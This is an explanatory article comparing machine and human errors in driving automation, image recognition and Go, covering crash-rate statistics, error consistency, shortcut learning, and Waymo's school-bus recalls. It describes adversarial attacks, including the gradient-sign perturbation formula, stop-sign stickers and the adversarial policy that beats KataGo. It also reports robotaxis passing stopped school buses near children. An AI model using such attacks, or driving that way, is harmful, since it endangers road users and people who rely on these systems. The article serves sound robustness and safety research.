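# How domain-specific AI systems fail, and whether human error rates are the right standard for them

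## Error rates, failure modes and benchmarks

A narrow, or domain-specific, artificial intelligence system does one kind of task, such as driving a car on a city's mapped streets or reading mammograms, the X-ray images in which doctors look for breast cancer. Because people did these tasks first, the usual way to judge a narrow system is to compare its mistakes with people's and to use it if it makes fewer.

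That comparison is harder than it looks, because a machine can make fewer mistakes than people in total and still make some that hardly any person would make. A transport regulator or a hospital then has to judge a system that is better than people overall but worse in some situations. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from driving, because it has the richest data and the liveliest public debate.

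### Automated driving and driver assistance

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the definitions that American regulators use. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include deciding where and when to go. A driverless car is one driven by an ADS, with nobody aboard taking any part.

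Almost every ADS is designed for a limited set of conditions, called its operational design domain, which covers places, roads, speeds, weather and times of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the description of an operational design domain as the developer's promise to the public about what the feature can do.

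Driver assistance is different from an automated driving system (ADS), although the two can look alike to a bystander. SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car controls its steering and speed together, but a person must watch both the road and the system and correct the system's mistakes. An ADS begins at Level 3, where the car does all the driving in some conditions and a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system must be able to bring itself to a safe stop without human help, and at Level 5 it has no restricted domain. A remote worker may still advise a Level 4 car. For example, if the car stops for an object in its lane, the worker can see through the cameras that it is an empty bag and clear the car to proceed, while the ADS continues to drive.

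When a Level 2 car crashes, the software and the driver supervising it have usually both failed, and when the driver catches a mistake in time, there is no crash to count. Level 2 crash records therefore measure the software and driver together. The crash record of an automated driving system (ADS) comes much closer to measuring the system alone.

American reporting rules also treat Level 2 systems and ADS differently. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes that happen while either kind of system is engaged or within 30 seconds of its use. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a Level 2 crash if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, the company must also report any crash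 after which a vehicle needs a tow, and many that only damage property, so the crash totals for the two kinds of system are not directly comparable.

### How often, and in what way

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the opportunities to make them, such as crashes per million miles or missed cancers per thousand women screened. A failure mode is a recurring way of failing that has an identifiable cause. If a car's software misjudged the distance to stopped lorries and repeatedly hit them, that would be a failure mode however often it happened. Two systems with the same error rate can have different failure modes, and eliminating a rare failure mode may barely change the error rate.

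An invented example shows the difference between error rates and failure modes. Suppose people and a machine are given the same 1,000 cases. People get 10 wrong and the machine gets 5 wrong, but 4 of the machine's 5 errors are on cases that people get right.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People right | 986 | 4 | 990 |
| People wrong | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 995 | 5 | 1,000 |

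Replacing the human with the machine removes nine errors, adds four new ones and leaves one case wrong either way, so the total falls from 10 to 5. The manufacturer can truthfully claim to have halved the errors, but if each error injures one person, the machine also injures four people whom a human would have spared. Those four people represent four new kinds of victim if each error has its own cause, or one new kind if a single defect causes them all.

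A regulator who knows only that a machine on the road has halved errors cannot tell whether it harms people who would otherwise have been safe. Suppose people make 10 errors, the machine makes 5, and *k* of these errors are shared. Replacing people with the machine removes 10 − *k* errors and adds 5 − *k* new ones, so the net reduction is 5 whatever the value of *k*. If *k* is 5, people would have made all the machine's errors too, and nobody is newly harmed. If *k* is 0, the machine spares ten people and injures five others.

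The example simplifies by treating people as though they all gave the same answer to each case. In practice, some drivers brake in time when others do not, so a case that people get right is one that most people, or careful people, get right.

It also depends on both sides facing the same cases. Medical researchers can arrange this by showing the same mammogram to a doctor and a program. On the road, only one driver, human or program, meets each situation, so the nine averted errors go unrecorded and only the four new ones appear in crash reports.

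The nearest substitute is to compare the mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) takes the driverless crashes among 828 ADS incidents from 2021 to 2024 and compares them with a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of the driverless total, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share depending on which crashes count as reportable. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path were also less common, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. A language model sorted the reports into crash types, and its labels matched the structured records only about three-quarters of the time. Jang's checks suggest that these errors probably make the single-vehicle gap look smaller than it is. The result on turning crashes is less certain because that category can't be checked directly against the federal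 records.

Comparing crash types by their share of all crashes is attractive because it requires no mileage data, but without mileage it cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than people. A type of crash can shrink as a share of the total while its number grows, if other types grow faster. The same type of crash can also result from different failure modes. One car may hit the vehicle in front because its sensors missed it, and another because its software expected the vehicle to move off, but both are recorded as rear-end collisions.

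### Exposure and outcome

An error rate divides the number of errors by exposure, which is the amount of activity in which an error could have happened, such as miles driven, trips made or patients screened. Suppose that one company reports 100 crashes over 50 million miles and another reports 20 over 4 million. The first had 2 crashes per million miles and the second had 5, so the company with more crashes has the lower crash rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that raw counts mix the behaviour of a system with the scale of its deployment and the conditions in which it works.

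NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies filing American crash reports need not submit their mileage or fleet size, and that the agency has not adjusted the crash counts for either. In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, urged NHTSA to require standardised mileage, but the agency declined. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the reports serve as an early warning of defects and are not at present meant for "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and that investigators can ask for mileage when they need it. This is a defensible way to look for defects, but it leaves outsiders dependent on the few operators that publish their miles.

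TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an IIHS study of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Over roughly 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. According to Jang, the study counted crashes serious enough to report to the police and compared Waymo with human drivers in the same areas and years, which is enough detail for another researcher to check or dispute the 68 per cent figure.

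Choosing which miles to count in a crash rate also involves judgement. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an opinion piece by a San Diego climate campaigner, reports that Waymo drove 121 million miles in California over 18 months, nearly half of them without a passenger. If that is right, dividing the same crashes by passenger-carrying miles alone would give a rate about twice as high. Empty miles matter as much as full ones to a cyclist who shares the street with the cars, so the rate should include both when the cyclist's risk is the concern. The higher rate is more relevant to a city that wants to know how many crashes occur per passenger journey, since the empty miles are part of providing the service.

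The numerator of an error rate needs to be chosen as carefully as the denominator. A driving system may do well on crashes and less well on injuries, or the reverse. Deaths are so much rarer than either that a fleet can build up a long record on crashes before anyone can estimate its death rate with much confidence. In medicine, a program that reads mammograms can miss a cancer or send a healthy woman for further tests, and a single error rate that adds the two together treats them as equally bad.

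Apparently objective outcomes can also mislead. Investigators often treat towing as a sign of a serious crash, but fleet operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. In the federal ADS files, Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed and 159 after which the other party's vehicle was, an imbalance that damage does not explain.

Injury rates can mislead in a similar way, because an empty car has no occupants to hurt. In Jang's comparison, someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human ones, but the driverless figure rises to 44 per cent for occupied cars. Empty cars therefore account for about two fifths of the apparent difference. Whether to correct for them depends on the question. An empty car does spare a person who might have been sitting in it, but that isn't evidence that the car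 drove any better.

Crash rates leave out some failures. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion article that accepts the 68 per cent figure as real progress, points to robotaxis that obstruct emergency crews or pass school buses. If a stationary robotaxi blocks a junction and delays an ambulance, someone may die without any collision.

### Whose error rate?

The figure of 4.06 crashes per million miles is one of many human crash rates. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) discusses a comparison by Cruise, another robotaxi company, with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Researchers estimated that these drivers had one crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million miles, which is sixteen times the other figure. The two estimates cover different drivers and streets and count different crashes, so they don't show that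 ride-hail drivers are sixteen times worse than others. The 2024 paper also warns of choices in the analysis that would make ride-hail driving look more dangerous than it is. The choice of estimate still matters, because a system with 10 crashes per million miles would look much safer than human drivers if compared with the ride-hail rate, but much less safe if compared with the lower one.

A human benchmark, the human performance a machine is compared with, has to specify which people it covers, in what conditions and on what outcome. The conditions should match the machine's operational design domain, meaning those it is designed to operate in. If a robotaxi drives only on dry city streets, a human average that includes icy rural roads at night will make it look better than it should, while one that includes many easy motorway miles will make it look worse.

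Which human drivers self-driving cars should be measured against became a question of public policy in the United States around 2017. Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, had told a symposium the year before that the country could not wait for perfect machines when it had just lost 35,200 people on its roads in a year. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill for a national framework that would also make exemptions for self-driving cars easier to get. The Department of Transportation issued voluntary guidelines, and California was preparing to allow tests with nobody on board. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, asked whether the cars should go on sale when they drive like teenagers or only when they drive like professionals. They favoured an early start over a wait for near-perfection,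 but admitted that no accepted method existed for telling when a car had reached whatever threshold the authorities might set.

People have since proposed at least six answers. *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, compares several of them.

- The average driver stands for everybody on the road, including the drunk, the exhausted and those reading their phones.
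- The attentive driver is an imaginary person who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the road.
- The careful and competent driver also reads the situation, and slows down near a school before any child steps out.
- The professional driver is somebody who drives for a living, such as a bus driver, and of whom the public expects more.
- A "several times safer" rule asks the machine to beat a human rate by some multiple.
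- Near-perfection asks for almost no crashes at all, whatever people manage.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The second requirement does not refer to human drivers, so a car could have a better crash rate than any person and still fail it if one identifiable hazard remained at a level that society would not accept.

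## How machine errors differ from human errors in image recognition and Go

In the invented example of 1,000 cases, the machine shared one error with people and made four of its own. Two judges who work in entirely different ways will still sometimes fail on the same case by chance, so a comparison of machine and human errors has to account for chance. Vision researchers have a standard way to do this.

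### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, took Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use to measure how far two raters agree, and applied it to the errors of people and image-recognition programs. They named the result error consistency. Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong, and

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

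Chance agreement is how often two observers would agree if their errors were unrelated. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, they would both be right on a fraction p₁p₂ of the pictures and both wrong on (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and chance agreement is the sum of the two. κ is 0 when the observers fail together no more often than chance predicts, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same pictures.

If a person and a program each get 90 of 100 pictures right and their errors are independent, they would be expected to agree on 0.81 + 0.01, or 82 per cent of them. If they agree on 84 per cent, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. They both get the same two pictures wrong, compared with one expected by chance, and each gets eight others wrong alone. Nearly all of their agreement comes from both being good at the task.

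The same calculation for the 1,000 invented cases gives a κ of about 0.13. Even if all five of the machine's errors had been among the people's ten, κ would have reached only 0.66, because the people would still have made five errors that the machine did not. A low κ may therefore partly reflect the machine's higher accuracy, so it needs to be read alongside both accuracies.

The measure also does not reflect which wrong answer each observer gave. If a person calls a cat a dog and a program calls it an oven, that counts as agreement under κ. A high κ also does not prove that two observers work in the same way, since different processes can give the same results, just as different sorting procedures can produce the same sorted list.

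Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. These networks were the standard image-recognition programs of the time, and they build up their answer from small patches of the picture. People and networks both scored about 96 per cent on ordinary photographs, which left few errors to compare. The researchers therefore also used line drawings, black silhouettes and "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Ten people saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories such as car, dog and chair.

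The cue-conflict images gave these results:

| Pair of observers | κ |
|---|---:|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a later standard network | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

People agreed moderately with one another about which pictures were hard, but the networks agreed with people hardly more than chance. As of 2020, eight years of progress on ImageNet had not changed that, except on silhouettes, where the more accurate networks made more human-like errors. The networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another, even when the networks' designs differed considerably.

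### Measurements on current vision models

Whether the gap has closed since then depends on the model and the task. *LAION-C* (2025), a test using images unlike the models' training data, reports κ of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models. These values are well above 0.068, but they come from different images, so they do not measure progress since 2020.

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, came closer to repeating the old experiment. They gave 45 models 80 of the silhouettes that the ten people had classified. The people were right 72 per cent of the time, and error consistency (κ) between pairs of them averaged 0.489, with a range of 0.150 to 0.812. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people. Only four of those also reached the human level of error consistency: Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5, all large general-purpose models. The median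 for the other thirty was 78 per cent of the human figure.

The models' higher accuracy does not explain the shortfall, because a model with 82 per cent accuracy and a person with 72 per cent could reach a κ of at most about 0.72, well above 0.489. Newer models are also not consistently more human-like. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ of all, at 0.589, but its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 0.329 with slightly better accuracy.

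These estimates are rough because they rest on only 80 pictures, and success on silhouettes is little evidence of how the models do on other tasks. Athreya and Malladi also asked the models which of three objects was the odd one out. Opus 4.6 matched the usual human choice 40 per cent of the time, compared with the 39 per cent it would have scored by always naming the object in the same position. The study is only indirect evidence about narrow systems, since it includes no driving or medical program. The closest systems it tested were 15 stand-alone image networks of the sort that engineers use as components, and the best of these had a κ of 0.453.

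*Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared people and models on six tests of chart reading and found that people's error patterns were much more similar to one another than to any model's. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares human and machine descriptions of scenes and reports that newer models make fewer errors of every type. The one type that remains significant suggests that the models sometimes rely on different parts of the picture than people do.

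The errors that remain tend to recur, so they are probably failure modes rather than random slips. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models three times each on following paths through an image and answering with a sequence of eight colours. Each model's runs agreed closely with one another, with κ from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

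A few general-purpose models now fail on the same silhouettes as people, but on most of the tasks tested, most models still fail on different images than people do. The κ values do not explain this difference. Two mechanisms account for many of the strangest errors in image recognition.

### Shortcut learning

A network learns from examples labeled with the right answer. The training procedure computes a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are, and adjusts the network's internal settings, or weights, to reduce it. Any pattern in the pictures that helps predict the label will reduce the loss, and nothing in the procedure favors the pattern that people intended the network to learn.

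In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs of cows and 1,000 of camels, 950 of the cows stand on grass and 950 of the camels on sand. A program that looks only at the ground will label 95 per cent of the photographs correctly. If the developers hold some of them back for a test, as they normally do, the program will score about 95 per cent on those too, because they have the same mix of backgrounds. The fault appears only when somebody uses the program in a place where half the cows stand on beaches. There it will mistake half the cows for camels, an error a child would not make.

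Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues called this shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the program. Texture is one example. On the cue-conflict images, networks trained on ImageNet tended to go by an object's texture, while people went by its shape. Texture and shape nearly always agree in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on texture does well until the two conflict. Medical programs can also rely on shortcuts, such as the marks a particular hospital leaves on its X-rays.

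A system that relies on shortcuts can beat people on a test and then fail on a case that people find trivial. Detecting shortcuts requires test data from a different source than the training data, because a thousand more photographs from the same farms would only confirm the 95 per cent result.

Developers usually respond to a failure by collecting more examples of it. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) doubted that this could ever be enough. Vision programs had failed on snow-covered lane markings, a road sign with a branch across it and a motorcycle lying on its side. Each repair needed a large new dataset, which might have to be collected again for every new sensor. She argued that people use experience and expectation to fill in the missing part of a stop sign, and that machine learning lacked this ability, which she called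 top-down reasoning. The recent silhouette results make so general a claim hard to defend, because 34 of 45 models recognised objects from their outlines better than people did. Her point about the data needed to fix each failure does not depend on that claim.

### Adversarial examples

A shortcut fails when a program happens to meet conditions in which the shortcut doesn't hold. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a program fail, often too slightly for a person to notice.

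The basic method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), runs the training procedure in reverse. In training, the procedure works out how the loss would change if each weight changed a little, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. The attacker leaves the weights alone and works out how the loss would change if each pixel changed a little. That set of numbers is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The attacker then moves every pixel a tiny step in the direction that raises the loss:

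x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original picture, L is the loss, ∇ₓL is the gradient, and ε is the size of the step. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, up or down, so every value moves by the same small amount.

Such small changes work because there are so many of them. A colour picture 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing each number by an amount too small to see shifts the network's score by 0.0001. The shifts add up to about 15 if they all push the score the same way, but if their directions are random, as in ordinary camera noise, they mostly cancel and leave a total of about 0.04. A network can therefore cope with natural noise of that size and still fail when an attacker chooses the direction of each change.

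Later attacks succeeded by changing only part of an image. Cummings describes one experiment in which four black and white stickers on a stop sign led a vision program to read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign, and another in which changing a single pixel produced the wrong label.

A program may be highly vulnerable to adversarial examples and still have an excellent record in ordinary use, because the carefully aligned changes in these examples hardly ever occur by accident. Its error rate in ordinary use therefore does not measure how it would perform on inputs chosen by an attacker.

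### Human illusions and the fairness of the tests

People also make strange visual errors. In the Kanizsa triangle, three discs with wedges cut out of them and three V-shaped lines make most people see a bright triangle that nobody has drawn. Cummings uses it to illustrate the human talent for filling in gaps, but seeing the triangle is also an error, which a program measuring the light at each point would not make. A list of things that fool only machines should be paired with a list of things that fool only people. On a road, though, the errors that only machines make matter more, because engineers designed its signs and markings for human eyes.

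Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, made a broader objection in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argued that researchers who test people against machines often confuse what a system knows with what it manages to show on a particular test, a distinction he borrowed from linguistics and psychology. A literate person with weak eyes, for example, may be unable to read a sign at 200 metres. Human eyes see sharply only near the centre of gaze, so a person may overlook a change that is fully present in a network's input. A network may have to pick one label from a fixed list, while a person can answer that the picture is just noise. Firestone proposes putting matching limits on people and machines before concluding that they differ in kind.

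In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people pictures that had fooled networks, including some that looked like television static, and asked which label a machine would have given. People picked the machine's label more often than chance. This suggests that the machine's answers were not entirely foreign to people, and that part of the apparent difference arose because people and machines had been asked different questions. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers re-examined the evidence in *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us About Human Vision?* (2020) and found that the agreement was weaker and more variable than it had seemed, and that it depended on which images and answer options the experimenters used. In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues found that very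 faint perturbations made for networks could bias people's choices in the same direction. The effect on people was slight, whereas the same kind of change can completely change a network's answer.

The error-consistency experiments meet part of Firestone's demand. People and networks had the same pictures and the same 16 categories, and the brief exposure gave people little time to think. However, the networks had trained on ordinary photographs with 1,000 finer labels, which the researchers converted into the 16. Firestone's objection is a good reason not to infer from a low κ that networks have learned nothing about shape. It has much less force against a judgement about safety, because a car that fails to respond to a stop sign is just as dangerous whether its system lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

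*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) questions whether adversarial errors are mistakes at all. The researchers altered training pictures so that a network misread them, for example taking a dog for a cat, and relabelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the pictures simply looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on them did well on normal, correctly labelled pictures. The faint patterns that made a dog register as a cat must therefore also occur in real cat pictures. On this view, the network has learned something true about the images, though people cannot see it, and calling its answer an error reflects a human preference about which features should count.

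The vulnerability is hard to remove because doing so means giving up information that improves accuracy. But a system that misclassifies a stop sign with stickers on it is still wrong, because the law and other drivers treat the sign as a stop sign. Features that an attacker can alter without altering the object are a poor basis for classification, even when they are useful.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

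Human and machine errors are easier to compare in the board game Go than in vision, because both players see the whole board and choose from the same legal moves. Players take turns placing a stone on a grid that is normally 19 by 19. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. Programs have played far better than any human for years, so a lack of general skill cannot explain their errors.

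In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for a weakness in KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. The researchers trained a second program to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could query KataGo's network but not inspect its weights, and in the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

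When KataGo played without search, the researchers' first attacker beat it in 99.9 per cent of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They trained another attacker against the repaired version, and it found a more serious weakness.

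The new attacker starts by building a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. For most of the game, it estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and that estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the whole ring and wins the game.

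The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the researchers put KataGo well above the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Amateurs beat the attacker, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, so no single ranking of skill can describe KataGo, the attacker and amateurs.

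People could use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional a win against anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

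Firestone's objection applies less here, since neither side had worse eyesight or a restricted list of answers. Ordinary players do not have KataGo's weakness, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, note that people can easily teach novices to defend against the attack. Someone could still object that no human champion has had to face an opponent who practised for thousands of processor-days against a copy of that champion that never learned from losing. Perhaps a person in that position would show weaknesses too.

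Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before them. KataGo's failure rate in normal play did not reveal it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later experiments, KataGo's developer gives an explanation that resembles shortcut learning. Rings of this kind rarely arise when the program plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn them properly, and what it has learned about ordinary groups does not carry over. The rings can vary in an enormous number of ways in size, shape and surroundings, and any one attacker will settle on one or two of these variations.

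### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers began adding encircled positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker against the improved networks, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different version of the same trick.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued practice on encircled positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which a defender trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against that defender. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, because some people suspected that the convolutional design was too local to recognise a large ring.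 They then trained new attackers against each version.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Extra practice, December 2023 | Encirclement | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra practice, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Extra practice, May 2024 | Encirclement | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Encirclement | 512 | 81% |
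| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Encirclement, final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Encirclement | 65,536 | 78% |

More search made the defended networks harder to beat. *Beyond the Board* reports that the attacker that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network won only 27 per cent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions, and that the one that won 81 per cent against the nine-round defender won only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. All three defences could stop, or nearly stop, the known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained attacker. The two new attackers that beat the nine-round defender needed about 5 and 26 per cent of the computing used to train it. To a human player, the new rings were only slight variations on the old one.

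The "gift" in the table is a different flaw. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this. The developer found that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions for these positions. The rule makes no difference in well over 99 per cent of positions, so failing to account for it adds almost nothing to the network's training error.

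*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more hopeful result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the network cut the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent. But those games came from an existing attacker, and Tseng and colleagues had already shown that defending against a known attack is easier than defending against a new one. The network would need to be tested against an opponent trained specifically to beat it before anyone could call the flaw repaired.

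The KataGo project posted a stronger network in March 2026, nearly two years after the latest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked, so their win rates may not apply to it. Its greater strength does not show that the blind spot is gone, because KataGo was already far stronger than any human when Wang and colleagues found the blind spot.

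## What driverless cars get wrong, and whether people get it wrong too

Researchers found KataGo's blind spot by building an opponent to look for it, but defects in driverless cars more often come to light when a car does something wrong in front of witnesses. If a manufacturer concludes that its vehicles have a safety defect, American law requires it to send NHTSA a report on the defect, its history and the remedy. Americans call this a recall, even if the company can fix the cars remotely with new software. Five recalls that Waymo filed between December 2025 and November 2026, and an older one from Cruise, give an unusually detailed picture of how these systems fail. The companies wrote these reports themselves, however, and have an interest in describing a defect as narrow and already repaired.

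To compare each failure with human driving, we can ask whether ordinary drivers do the same thing and, if so, whether they do it for the same reason. A failure that hardly any sober, attentive driver would make differs in kind from human error. If many drivers do the same thing for other reasons, only the cause differs.

### School buses and a conflict between rules

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on or off. Other vehicles must stop and wait until the arm folds back, because children may be crossing in front of the bus, where an approaching driver cannot see them. State laws vary on four-lane roads and roads with medians (Education Week, 2026).

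In the autumn of 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, turned left around it and drove past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It designs its cars to wait for stopped school buses and to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses. The two rules had worked together until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking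 the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. Presumably the new software sometimes predicted that a stopped bus was about to move when it was not.

In the first incident that Waymo traced to this defect, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then continued past the extended arm. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. Waymo sent corrected software to the fleet between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo knew of no collisions connected with the defect and of 12 police citations, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November.

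That explanation does not cover everything the cars did. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six incidents in the city "since May", which is three months before the August release. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman objects that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed, and at least one car that stopped only when it was almost past the bus. A rule about clearing the way might explain why a waiting car set off again, but not why another car failed to wait.

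The incidents continued after the repair. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo from the Texas city's school district, listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that new software was in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, since the rollout lasted until 17 November. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while school buses were running. Waymo declined because it believed the software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

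The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By then, the whole fleet had been running the corrected software for two months.

One of the January incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a five-lane Austin street. Four vehicles with human drivers went past the bus. Meanwhile, the Waymo sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the Waymo drove past the bus, followed by a fifth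 human-driven vehicle.

The Austin and Atlanta incidents therefore probably involve at least three failure modes. One car set off to avoid blocking the bus, another never yielded, and a third acted on a person's wrong answer. A bus camera records the same violation each time, but fixing the first failure mode would not fix the other two.

In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the repair had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as explaining that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. At least 14 of Austin's first 24 came before the rollout began, so the agency must be counting many later incidents or ones elsewhere. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety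 violations*. That period included the summer holidays, but the new school year was more than two months old. At the previous autumn's rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 15 violations in ten weeks. The absence of citations is therefore some evidence of improvement, though citations include only the incidents that somebody notices and the police pursue.

### Do people do better around school buses?

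American drivers illegally pass stopped school buses about 42 million times a year. Education Week takes that figure from the association of state school-transport directors, which estimates it from surveys. Some of the Austin videos show people driving past a bus alongside a Waymo. People do it because they are impatient, distracted or unaware of the law, but none of those reasons applies to a driverless car that commits the same violation by moving off to avoid blocking the bus.

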